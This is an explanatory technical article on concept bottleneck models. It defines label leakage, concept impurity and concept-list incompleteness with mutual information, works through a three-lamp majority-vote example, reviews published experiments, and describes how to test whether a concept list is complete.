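# Telling apart leakage, impurity and incompleteness in concept bottleneck models

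## How concept bottleneck models work and what they promise

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that computes its answer in two stages. The first stage turns an input into scores for a list of concepts that people have named in advance. The second computes the answer from those scores alone. In the usual example, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the answer is the species.

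Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals around 2009, but networks trained to predict the answer directly from pixels soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and penalising each unit during training when its output differs from the annotation for its concept. The practical appeal is that someone who sees that the model has scored a bird's black wings as brown can overwrite that score and get a new species prediction, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't allow.

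The concept encoder *g* maps the photograph *x* to one output per concept, and the label head *f* maps those outputs to a species. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

### The bird dataset

The standard test bed is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not birders marked each photograph for 312 yes/no attributes. Their answers are noisy; for example, workers may disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, they labeled every crow black-winged. They then dropped any attribute present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

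Because of the vote, CUB's "true" concept values describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a crow whose wings are out of sight still has the annotation "black wings". Together, the 112 values identify the species. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear head (a weighted sum of the concept values for each species) trained on the true values reached 100% accuracy, while the same kind of head reached 84.9% on a cut-down list of 22 concepts. CUB is therefore convenient for studying a complete concept list, or an incomplete one made by deleting concepts, but it is a poor guide to how often real concept lists are complete.

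### What the encoder passes on

Concept outputs can be hard or soft. A hard output is either 0 or 1, such as 1 if the wings are black and 0 if they are not. A soft output is a continuous score, either a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, the unbounded number that a network converts into a probability. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6, so probabilities near 0 or 1 are more spread out on the logit scale.

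Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that soft outputs carry more information than the encoder's confidence in each concept. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a head trained on the soft outputs got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, reverse this finding, reporting that hard outputs carry more extra information than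 soft ones.

Papers use "hard" and "soft" differently. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, reserve "hard" for models whose two parts were also trained separately, and "soft" for models whose parts were trained together on probabilities. Their hard and soft models therefore differ in both the type of concept values and the training method.

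### Three ways to train

In independent training, the encoder learns from photographs and concept annotations while the head learns from the true concept values and the species. The two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's actual outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both parts together by minimising a single sum:

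total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept relative to a wrong species. When λ is near zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and training does little to make its middle units match their names. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

Only joint training uses species errors to update the encoder, and on CUB it lowers the species error. Koh and colleagues, using a λ of 0.01, measured a species error of 19.9% for the joint model, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard classifier with no concepts had an error of 17.5%. The joint model's concept error was no worse than the others' (3.1% against 3.4%), so concept accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder improved species predictions by putting extra information in its outputs.

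### Corrections, and what users want

An intervention replaces a concept's output with its true value, and the head then recomputes the label. If the outputs are hard or are probabilities, the person enters 0 or 1. Logits have no natural "true" value, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of that unit's outputs over the training data. They also corrected related attributes together, reasoning that a person asked about a wing would name its colour rather than answer a separate yes/no question for each colour.

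Their second task was grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from stored annotations, not from radiologists at work, so results like this are optimistic to the extent that real experts make mistakes. An intervention also changes only a number inside the model, so it shows what the model would predict for a bird with black wings, not what causes a bird to be a crow.

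*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists three properties that researchers usually want from these models: task fidelity (accurate labels), concept fidelity (accurate concepts) and intervenability (labels that get better as a person corrects more concepts). Intervenability does not follow from the other two, because a network can predict both wing colour and species well while the species prediction hardly depends on the wing-colour output. Correcting the wing colour would then barely change the species prediction. In the x-ray task, Koh and colleagues even found that a joint model with a λ of 0.01 made slightly larger errors after they replaced its concept outputs with the true values.

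### Measuring information

We need a way to measure information before we can say that an output carries "something extra". The basic measure is entropy, which the Scholarpedia article *Mutual information* explains as the number of yes/no questions it takes to guess an outcome with the best questioning strategy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. A species drawn at random from 200 equally likely ones has an entropy of about 7.6 bits.

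Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss but gets it wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the report and the coin share 0.53 bits of information.

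Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), measures how much information Y adds about X once Z is known. If a second friend repeats what the first one said, the second report shares 0.53 bits with the coin on its own but adds nothing once the first report is known. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Suppose someone flips two fair coins and announces only whether they match. The announcement alone gives no information about the first coin, but it reveals that coin to anyone who has seen the second, so the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Conditional mutual information is the quantity that matters for a concept list because it measures what the photograph adds about the species once the true concepts are known.

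A yes/no concept or a hard output can carry at most 1 bit of information about anything. A soft output has no such limit, which is one way to explain the result of the digit experiment. Researchers cannot compute the information in a continuous output exactly, so they have to estimate it from samples. Parisini and colleagues warn that the bias of the estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so estimates for single scores and for long vectors are not comparable.

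The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a cruder but more robust measure. For the concept "black wings", it is the chance that a random photograph of a black-winged bird gets a higher score than a random photograph of a bird without black wings. Perfect sorting gives 1.0, and random scores give 0.5. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when most answers are "no". In CUB, roughly nine attributes are absent for each one present, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. The concept errors of about 3% quoted above should therefore be compared with that model's 10% error, not with the 50% error of coin flips.

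The AUC can also measure how well the output for one concept predicts another. Mahinpei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict each concept from each individual output. If the concepts are unrelated in the data, the output for black wings should predict black wings with an AUC near 1.0 and any other concept with an AUC near 0.5.

### Two designs with extra room

When the concept list falls short, a strict bottleneck costs accuracy, and two designs that try to recover it recur throughout the literature. The first is the concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. For each concept the encoder computes two vectors from the photograph, one standing for "present" and one for "absent", together with a probability *p* that the concept is present. The head receives a blend:

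*p* × (present vector) + (1 − *p*) × (absent vector)

If *p* is 0.1 but a person knows that the wings are black, they can set *p* to 1 so that the head receives only the "present" vector. Training includes random corrections like this so that the head also fits corrected inputs. But the concept annotations are compared only with *p*, not with the vectors. The vectors vary between photographs and can also contain a lot of information about the species besides wing colour. A correction selects one of the two vectors but does not remove this extra information.

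A hybrid model keeps one output per named concept and adds a residual channel of extra activations that belong to no named concept but also feed the head. The channel can be a single unit, as in one experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, or far larger than the concept list: Espinosa Zarlenga tested 500 unnamed activations beside 22 named concepts. Usually, correcting a concept overwrites its named output but leaves the residual channel unchanged. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side route from input to label might already reflect the concept a person is trying to correct. The newest variant, from Marcou and colleagues, models named and unnamed activations with one joint probability distribution, so correcting a concept also shifts the residual activations that vary with it.

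### Three failures to keep apart

Leakage, impurity and incompleteness are three ways concept bottleneck models can fall short of their intended benefits. Papers often conflate them, using "leakage" for both of the first two.

- **Label leakage:** a concept's output carries more information about the label than the concept's true value does.
- **Concept impurity:** a concept's output carries more information about other concepts than its true value does.
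- **Concept incompleteness:** the input holds information about the label that the true values of all the listed concepts leave out.

The wording for label leakage follows *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study that scores leakage separately from the extra information that concept outputs carry about each other. Incompleteness is a different kind of problem from both because it concerns the concept list and the task, and it exists before anyone trains a model.

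Leakage, impurity and incompleteness need to be separated because each calls for a different test and a different fix. Parisini and colleagues advise checking the concept list first by training several heads on the true concept values, then looking for more concepts if no head is accurate enough. Comparing the trained outputs with the true concepts reveals label leakage, and the remedies are a higher λ or a less expressive kind of output. For impurity, they suggest an encoder that learns how the concepts are actually related. A wrong diagnosis wastes effort, since in their experiments raising λ did not in general prevent leakage when the concept list was incomplete.

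## Defining the three failures on one small example

The output for "black wings" should carry some information about the species, because the concept's true value does. It carries too much only if it carries more information than the true value. All the definitions below therefore use the true concept values as their standard. Cᵢ is the true value of concept *i*, Ĉᵢ is the encoder's output for that concept, C is the list of all true concept values, X is the input and Y is the label.

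- **Label leakage** in output *i*: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- **Impurity** in output *i* with respect to another concept *j*: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
- **Incompleteness** of the list: I(Y; X | C) > 0

For label leakage and impurity, the left side minus the right side gives the size of the failure in bits. Incompleteness is already defined as a number of bits, and its definition doesn't include the encoder's output.

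The right-hand sides matter because real concepts overlap. If most black-winged birds also have black tails, even a perfect output for "black wings" carries information about tails. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) raised this point in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* against metrics from disentanglement learning, where the goal is to split data into independent factors. These metrics penalize any dependence between outputs, so a model that exactly reproduced the highly correlated concepts in CUB would score badly.

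Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper in defense of leakage prints the inequality for impurity incorrectly, with the index *i* for both concepts. This version compares the information output *i* carries about concept *i* with the information concept *i* carries about itself. It can never hold, because a concept's information about itself is its whole entropy, and no output can exceed that. *Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a set of slides on the same paper, describes leakage as unnecessary information about other concepts or about the task, so the second concept in the formula should be *j*.

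### Three lamps and a majority vote

Suppose every picture shows three lamps, *a*, *b* and *d* (the letter C is already taken), and each lamp is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The label is "yes" if at least two lamps are on. Before anyone looks at the picture, the label has an entropy of 1 bit.

If lamp *a* is on, the label is "yes" three times in four. That leaves 0.811 of the label's 1 bit of uncertainty, so a single lamp gives 0.189 bits of information about the label. Two lamps agree half the time, and when they do, they determine the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the remaining lamp, so the full bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore half a bit, and two lamps give 0.5 bits. All three give 1 bit.

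The table shows five models of this task. Every output except the one for *a* equals its true concept, and the head predicts the label as accurately as its inputs allow. Lamp *e*, which appears in one row, is a fourth lamp with its own coin and doesn't count towards the label.

| Concept list | Output for *a* carries | Incompleteness (bits) | Label leakage (bits) | Impurity (bits) | Label accuracy |
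|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a* only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| *a*, *b* | *a* and *d* | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 | 100% |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | *a* and *d* | 0 | 0.311 | 1 about *d* | 100% |
| *a*, *b*, *d*, *e* | *a* and *e* | 0 | 0 | 1 about *e* | 100% |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | *a* and the label | 0 | 0.811 | 0.311 about *b*, 0.311 about *d* | 100% |

If the list is {*a*, *b*} and the hard outputs are always right, the encoder has no fault. The head gets the label right whenever the two lamps agree and has to guess otherwise, so its accuracy is 75%. More training can't raise this accuracy while the outputs stay clean.

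Now the encoder gives a soft output for *a*, which is 0.05 if *a* and *d* are both off, 0.15 if only *d* is on, 0.85 if only *a* is on, and 0.95 if both are on. Rounded to 0 or 1, the output always matches *a*, so a check of concept accuracy would show no errors. But the head can recover *d* from the small differences, which raises label accuracy to 100%. The output now gives 0.5 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.189 bits from the true *a*, so the leakage is 0.311 bits. There is no impurity because the output gives no information about *b*, the only other concept on the list.

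The leakage of 0.311 bits is smaller than the 0.5 bits that were missing. Lamp *d* provides 0.311 bits to someone who knows only *a*, but 0.5 bits to someone who knows both *a* and *b*. A score computed one output at a time can therefore understate how much information the head gains.

Adding *d* to the list leaves the output for *a* unchanged but makes that output impure by one bit. Impurity depends on which concepts people have named, so improving the list can increase a model's impurity. The label leakage also stays at 0.311 bits, although the head no longer needs it because the output for *d*, where that information belongs, now supplies it.

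Lamp *e* gives the opposite combination. If the output for *a* also shows whether *e* is on, it carries one bit about another listed concept but nothing extra about the label, so no test based on the label would find the added information.

The last row is the hardest to classify. The encoder has put the label into the output for *a*, so the label leakage is 0.811 bits. The output has also gained 0.311 bits about each of *b* and *d*, because they help to determine the label. For example, if *a* is off and the label is "yes", then *b* and *d* must both be on. Someone who tested only for impurity would find some and might start looking for an encoder that confuses lamps, when the cause is the training signal from the label.

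This overlap is general because, when the listed concepts fix the label, any extra information about the label is also information about the other concepts taken together. It may not be information about any one of them alone. Suppose the output for *a* also shows whether *b* and *d* match, like the announcement about two coins in the previous section. This provides 0.311 bits about the label but none about *b* alone or *d* alone, so impurity is zero because it is defined for one concept at a time.

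### Where the comparisons can mislead

Label leakage is a net figure, so a loss of information can hide a gain. Take the list {*a*, *b*} again, and suppose the output named *a* shows lamp *d* and carries nothing about *a*. Any single lamp gives 0.189 bits about the label, so the label leakage is zero. The impurity is also zero, because lamp *d* isn't on the list. Concept accuracy reveals the problem, because the output is right about *a* only half the time. The definitions are therefore safe only alongside a check that each output predicts its own concept.

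Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage in a way that avoids this trap:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C)

This is the information about the label that all the outputs together add to what all the true concepts already provide. For the swapped lamp it is 0.5 bits, because *a*, *b* and *d* together always determine the label.

However, the measure is always zero when the concept list is complete. The encoder computes its outputs from the input alone, so the outputs can't add more information about the label than the input does, and leakage in this sense can never exceed the incompleteness of the list. The measure is zero even in the last row of the table, where the output for *a* contains the label outright. The formula is suitable for measuring how far the outputs make up for missing concepts. The output-by-output comparison, which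 this account uses, is better for finding information in the wrong place.

A hard output that is always right is identical to its concept, so it can have neither label leakage nor impurity. It can carry extra information only if it is sometimes wrong. For example, a hard output for *a* that copied the label would be right about the lamp 75% of the time and would leak 0.811 bits.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested meaningless concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values, and each boundary defined a yes/no concept by which side an image fell on. With 100 such concepts, a head predicted whether the digit was even with 78% accuracy from hard values and 92% from soft ones. They took the 78% as a sign that even hard concepts can encode more than people intend. By the definitions above, information in the true yes/no values is not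 leakage, so only the 14-point gap between soft and hard values could be due to leakage.

### Other ways to write incompleteness

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept list as incomplete when it can't fully explain the label, written H(Y | C) > 0. This differs from I(Y; X | C) > 0 when labels are noisy. Suppose someone reverses the lamp label at random one time in ten. Even with all three lamps on the list, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. The reversals don't depend on the picture, so no new concept drawn from it could reduce that uncertainty. The list is therefore incomplete by the paper's definition, even though I(Y; X | C) is zero.

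The two formulas agree in the setting that Verghese and colleagues study. The researchers assume that the label is a function of the listed concepts and some unlisted ones, and that an ideal model can recover all of them from the input. Real labels often contain errors or judgment calls, and people using the entropy formula on such labels would look for concepts that don't exist.

The slides by Espinosa Zarlenga give a third definition, in which a list is incomplete when I(X; Y) is far greater than I(C; Y). If the input reveals every true concept value, the difference between them equals I(Y; X | C). This equality can fail when the annotators know something that the picture doesn't show. Suppose lamp *b* is behind a post in every picture, but the annotators know its state, and the list is {*a*, *b*}. The picture shows *a* and *d*, so the picture and the list each give 0.5 bits about the label,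 and the difference is zero. Yet someone who has the list would still gain 0.5 bits from seeing lamp *d* in the picture. CUB's annotations can also include details missing from the picture, since they describe the species and not the photograph. The conditional formula gives the right answer whether or not the input reveals every concept value.

### The same task in a 2021 experiment

Mahinpei and colleagues had already trained networks on this majority rule, with numbers in place of lamps. They drew three independent coordinates from a normal distribution centered on zero. Each concept indicated whether one coordinate was positive, and the label indicated whether at least two were. The networks received seven features computed from the coordinates: sin(*w*) + *w* and cos(*w*) + *w* for each coordinate *w*, and the sum of the three squares. They used joint training, with 2,000 training examples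 and 1,000 test examples.

They compared three models:

- M1 had one output for each of the three concepts.
- M2 had outputs for only two concepts and no room for anything else.
- M3 had outputs for the same two concepts plus a spare unit with no concept attached.

M2 reached an AUC of 0.999 on the label. A network trained on the true values of the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%.

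In the lamp example, the highest possible AUC from two true concepts is 0.875. Take a random "yes" picture and a random "no" picture. Ranking them by the two visible lamps gives the right order unless exactly one of those lamps is on in each picture. That happens a quarter of the time, and the order is then a guess that is wrong half the time, so the AUC is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. M2 scored higher than this, which no head could do with clean outputs, so its outputs must have carried information about the third concept.

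The paper gives the highest possible accuracy as about 83%. It should be 75%. The 83% comes from assuming that two concepts supply two thirds of the needed information and that a guess at the third is right half the time. But the third concept matters only when the other two disagree, which happens in half the examples. A guess is right in half of those, which gives 75% overall, the accuracy that the paper's own network reached. M2's accuracy was above 90% for every λ up to 0.1, so the error makes its advantage look smaller than it was.

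To find where the extra information was, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the AUC of each unit's output for each concept. The concepts were independent, so an AUC well above 0.5 for another unit's concept is a sign of impurity.

| Model | Units' AUC for their own concepts | Named units' AUC for each other's concepts | Named units' AUC for the missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (complete list) | above 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.67 | none missing |
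| M2 (two concepts) | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.64 and 0.66 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| M3 (two concepts, spare unit) | above 0.999 | 0.59 and 0.60 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

The AUC of 0.75 in M2 may understate how much information about the missing concept has leaked. The four-valued score in the lamp example fully determines *d*, but ranking pictures by that score also gives an AUC of exactly 0.75 for *d*, because *a* accounts for the large steps in the score and *d* only for the small ones. An AUC computed from a raw score can therefore look modest even when a flexible head could recover nearly all the leaked information.

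M1 is the more surprising result. Its concept list was complete and its units predicted their own concepts almost perfectly, yet each unit also carried information about the other two concepts. The last row of the lamp table suggests that label leakage alone could account for most of this impurity. If the score for *a* rose a little whenever the label was "yes", sorting by that score would give an AUC of 0.625 for *b*, close to the measured 0.63 to 0.67. The published AUCs aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because a unit that combined the input features imprecisely might produce similar values.

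M3 tested whether a spare, unnamed unit would learn the missing concept and keep it out of the named units. The spare unit's AUC on the missing concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and in some runs the unit also carried information about the named concepts. An AUC near 0 means that a unit ranks the examples in reverse. Nothing in training determines the direction of an unnamed unit, so some of the spread may come from runs in which it learned the concept in reverse. The named units' scores are better evidence of whether the spare unit helped. Their AUCs on the missing concept were still 0.68 and 0.69, only slightly lower than in M2, so the spare unit had not kept the concept out of them.

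### How authors use the words

In that 2021 paper, "leakage" means any information in an output beyond its concept, and a unit is "pure" if it predicts its own concept and no other. Later authors kept both words but defined them differently.

In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced "impurities" as more information in a concept than people intend, which, read literally, includes information about the label. Their measure considers only information about other concepts, and it counts missing information as well as extra. If two lamps usually match, an output that is often wrong about *a* will predict *b* less well than the true *a* does, and their score counts that shortfall as impurity. Here, "impurity" means only the extra information.

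Verghese and colleagues use "information leakage" for extra information about either other concepts or the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* uses "concept leakage" only for label-specific information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also requires that the information help predict the label, but adds that it must not fit the concept's meaning. In its example, a model raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the output for "young". People ultimately care about meaning, but it is hard to measure, so the comparison with true values serves as a proxy.

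Two other definitions depend heavily on the concept list. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as information outside the concept set. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the model's label accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, or zero if the model does no better than that. The paper exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that best accuracy.

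These choices lead to different verdicts on the same model. The table applies each definition to three rows of the lamp example.

| Definition | *a* and *d* in one output, list {*a*, *b*} | *a* and *d* in one output, list {*a*, *b*, *d*} | *a* and *e* in one output, list {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output against true concept | 0.311 bits label leakage | 0.311 bits label leakage, 1 bit impurity | 1 bit impurity |
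| Makonnen and colleagues | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 |
| *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* | 25 percentage points | 0 | 0 |
| *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* | leakage | none | none |
| *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* | leakage | leakage | none |

When the list is too short, the hidden lamp counts as leakage under all five definitions. Once *d* is on the list, there is no leakage under three of them, although the output for *a* is unchanged. A paper that reports "no leakage" on a complete list may therefore do so only because of the definition it uses.

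Even the paired scores CTL and ICL don't match the terms here exactly. *Measuring What Matters* describes ICL as comparing two outputs with each other, rather than one output with another concept's true value. If the outputs for *a* and *b* both carried the unlisted lamp *d*, they would share a bit and ICL would detect it, even though neither output would carry information about the other's concept.

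Authors also disagree about whether incompleteness is a failure in itself or only a cause of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues link the two by saying that leakage occurs when the input still helps to predict the label after the concepts are known. Verghese and colleagues make the weaker claim that incomplete lists make leakage more likely, which fits the 2021 results better. M2's units carried more information about the missing concept than M1's units carried about each other's concepts, so the incomplete list did encourage leakage. But M1's outputs were impure even though its list was complete. The model in the first row of the lamp table has an incomplete list and perfectly clean outputs, and its only symptom is that it gets a quarter of the labels wrong.

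## Testing whether the concept list is complete

Researchers can test a concept list before they train a concept encoder, because the test needs only a dataset with labels and true concept values. They should run this test first because its result affects how to interpret later measurements. Suppose a bottleneck model identifies the right species in 90% of bird photographs. If no head could do better than 75% from the true concept values, the model's concept outputs must carry information about the species that the true values lack. If a head could reach 100% from the true values, the model's 90% accuracy does not show whether there is leakage.

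The 75% and the 100% are true-concept ceilings, meaning the best label accuracy that any head can reach from the true concept values. Parisini and colleagues use a similar reference when they measure how much accuracy a model loses after a person corrects every concept. They compare the corrected model with a head of the same kind trained on true concepts, so they don't mistake a weakness of the concept list or the head for leakage.

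### The procedure

The test has three steps:

1. Train several heads on the true concept values, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones such as small neural networks. The best accuracy on held-out examples is the estimate of the true-concept ceiling.
2. Train an ordinary network to predict the label from the raw input, without any concepts.
3. Compare the two accuracies. If the network does clearly better, the input holds information about the label that the heads did not get from the concepts.

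In the three-lamp example with only *a* and *b* on the list, the best head reaches 75% and a network that takes the pictures as input can reach 100%, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because the network may miss some of the information in the input, and the annotations may contain information that the input lacks. For example, a head that Parisini and colleagues trained on the true values of a cut-down list of 22 CUB concepts reached 83.6% accuracy, while the standard classifier of Koh and colleagues reached 82.5% from the photographs. The short list would pass the test, although the head still got about 16% of the birds wrong. A better test compares the head with a third model that receives both the photograph and the true concept values. This comparison matches the definition of incompleteness, I(Y; X | C), which is the uncertainty about the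 label that remains given the concepts alone, minus the uncertainty that remains given both the concepts and the input.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. With only lamp *a* on the list, the best head is right 75% of the time. Adding lamp *b* raises the information about the label from 0.189 to 0.5 bits but leaves the accuracy at 75%. With lamp *a* alone, each prediction has a 75% chance of being right. With both lamps, the label is certain for half the pictures and has even odds for the other half. Cross-entropy reflects this improvement. It is the average of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability that a head gave to the correct label. For a well-trained head, cross-entropy on held-out data approximates H(Y | C).

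### Separating missing concepts from noise

A head can do badly on the true concepts because the list lacks something or because the labels are partly random. The following identity separates the two:

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C)

The left side is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. The first term on the right is incompleteness, the part of that uncertainty that the input could remove. The second term is noise, the part that remains even when both the concepts and the input are known.

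Randomly reversed lamp labels are one source of noise. Reversing 11% of them makes the noise term almost exactly 0.5 bits. With only *a* and *b* on the list, the uncertainty is 0.75 bits, of which 0.5 is noise and 0.25 is incompleteness. The best head is right about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the model that predicts from the picture.

The two 2026 papers define incompleteness differently. Verghese and colleagues use the left side of this identity, and Espinosa Zarlenga uses the first term on the right. A head trained on true concepts can estimate only the left side, so the procedure also needs a model that receives the input.

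Verghese and colleagues computed a score from the left side. They drew 210 lists of 50 attributes from CUB's full set of 312, favouring informative attributes in some lists and uninformative ones in others. For each list, they trained a linear head on the true attribute values and divided its cross-entropy by that of a classifier based only on how common each species was. A score of 0 would mean that the concepts fully determine the species, and a score of 1 that they provide no information about it. The 80 lists they kept for their experiments scored between 0.597 and 0.863, so between about 4.6 and 6.6 of the original 7.6 bits remained unexplained. These scores reflect noise and the limits of a linear head as well as missing concepts. They can still rank lists of equal length, because the noise term is the same for every list as long as the annotations contain no information about the species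 beyond what is in the photograph.

Unlike errors in the labels, errors in the concept values can make the test show a gap even when every relevant lamp is on the list. If annotators record lamp *a* wrongly one time in ten, the picture adds information about the label because it shows the lamp's real state. More concepts might narrow the gap, but more careful annotation addresses the cause directly.

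### Heads that are too simple

Suppose the label is "yes" when two fair coins match, and both coins are on the list, so the list is complete. A linear head multiplies each coin's value by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. No choice of weights gets more than three of the four combinations right, so the head's accuracy is at most 75%, the same as the best head's in the lamp example when a lamp is missing. A small neural network given the same two coins reaches 100%.

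Parisini and colleagues produced both faults on purpose. In one experiment they removed concepts from five datasets:

- a tabular version of the majority task, with correlated concepts
- dSprites, which has images of squares, ellipses and hearts
- 3dshapes, which has images of coloured solids in a room
- CUB
- HAM10K, which has images of skin lesions that are benign or malignant

The other experiment kept every concept but changed the label in the first three datasets so that a linear head would no longer fit it. Before these changes, the heads scored 1.00 on every dataset.

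| Dataset | Concepts removed | True-concept ceiling after removal | Linear head, all concepts, changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular majority task | 1 of 3 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| CUB | 90 of 112 | 0.84 | not tested |
| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 0.84 | not tested |

The accuracy ceiling on dSprites can be checked by hand. Squares and ellipses make up two thirds of the images, and their labels depend on size and rotation, which stayed on the concept list. The labels for hearts depend on horizontal and vertical position, which were removed. The head can therefore only guess among four equally likely labels for hearts, so its accuracy is at most 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

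The tabular result in the last column is harder to explain. Under the published formula, the changed label is "yes" when *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ − *c*₁*c*₂ is at least 2, which happens exactly when concept 3 and at least one of the other two are present. The linear rule *c*₁ + *c*₂ + 2*c*₃ ≥ 3 gives the same answer in all eight cases, so a fully trained linear head should score 1.00, not 0.69. Either the experiment used a different formula or training stopped before the head reached its best accuracy. Undertraining can lower accuracy just as a missing concept can, so each head's accuracy should be checked to confirm that it has stopped improving.

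Parisini and colleagues then trained joint models with soft outputs at low, middle and high λ. They counted one group of models as leakier than another if at least one of the two leakage scores, CTL and ICL, was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower. Models with incomplete lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons, and models with an overly simple head leaked more in 7 of 9. Three of those nine comparisons involve the doubtful tabular label. A high λ generally did not make up for the wrong head.

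Both faults lower the accuracy on true concepts and raise the leakage scores, so neither measurement shows which fault a model has. The finished model's accuracy can hide an incomplete list. At low λ, models with incomplete lists predicted labels about as well as models with complete ones, because leakage supplied the missing information.

Researchers can separate the causes by keeping the concept values fixed and changing only the head. If a more flexible head closes the gap, the first head was too simple. If accuracy levels off below that of the model that sees the input, the concept values lack useful information that the input contains. For yes/no concepts, no head can beat a lookup table that stores the most common label for each combination of values in the same population, because every head must give the same answer to examples with identical concept values. The tables for the two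 coins and for lamps *a* and *b* both have four rows, but the coin table is always right, while the lamp table is wrong a quarter of the time.

Lookup tables work only for short lists. Fifty yes/no concepts have more than 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so many examples will have a combination that no other example shares. The table can then score 100% on the data it was built from by memorising it. For long lists, researchers have to rely on how well several kinds of head perform on held-out examples, which may underestimate the ceiling when data is scarce.

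### A score for concepts found inside a network

The best-known completeness score answers a slightly different question. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether a set of concepts explains the predictions of a network that someone has already trained. Their concepts are directions in the network's internal activations, which an algorithm finds without human annotations. The score is:

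completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

To get the first accuracy, they measure how strongly each part of an input points along each concept direction. They train a small network to turn these measurements back into activations, then pass the result through the original network's remaining layers. A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means the accuracy is no better than guessing.

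The score compares the concepts with the network's accuracy, so a high score doesn't show that they are complete for the task. Suppose a network never learned to use lamp *d* and gets 75% of the majority labels right. Concepts for *a* and *b* would match that accuracy and score 1, even though they leave out half a bit of information about the label that is in the picture. The concept scores are also continuous measurements taken from the network, so unlike true annotations, they can carry more information than their names suggest.

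Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with a label that depends on whether an odd number of coins landed heads. Someone who knows how every coin but one landed can only guess the label, so a single missing concept cuts the score from 1 to 0. The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence of how many concepts are missing.

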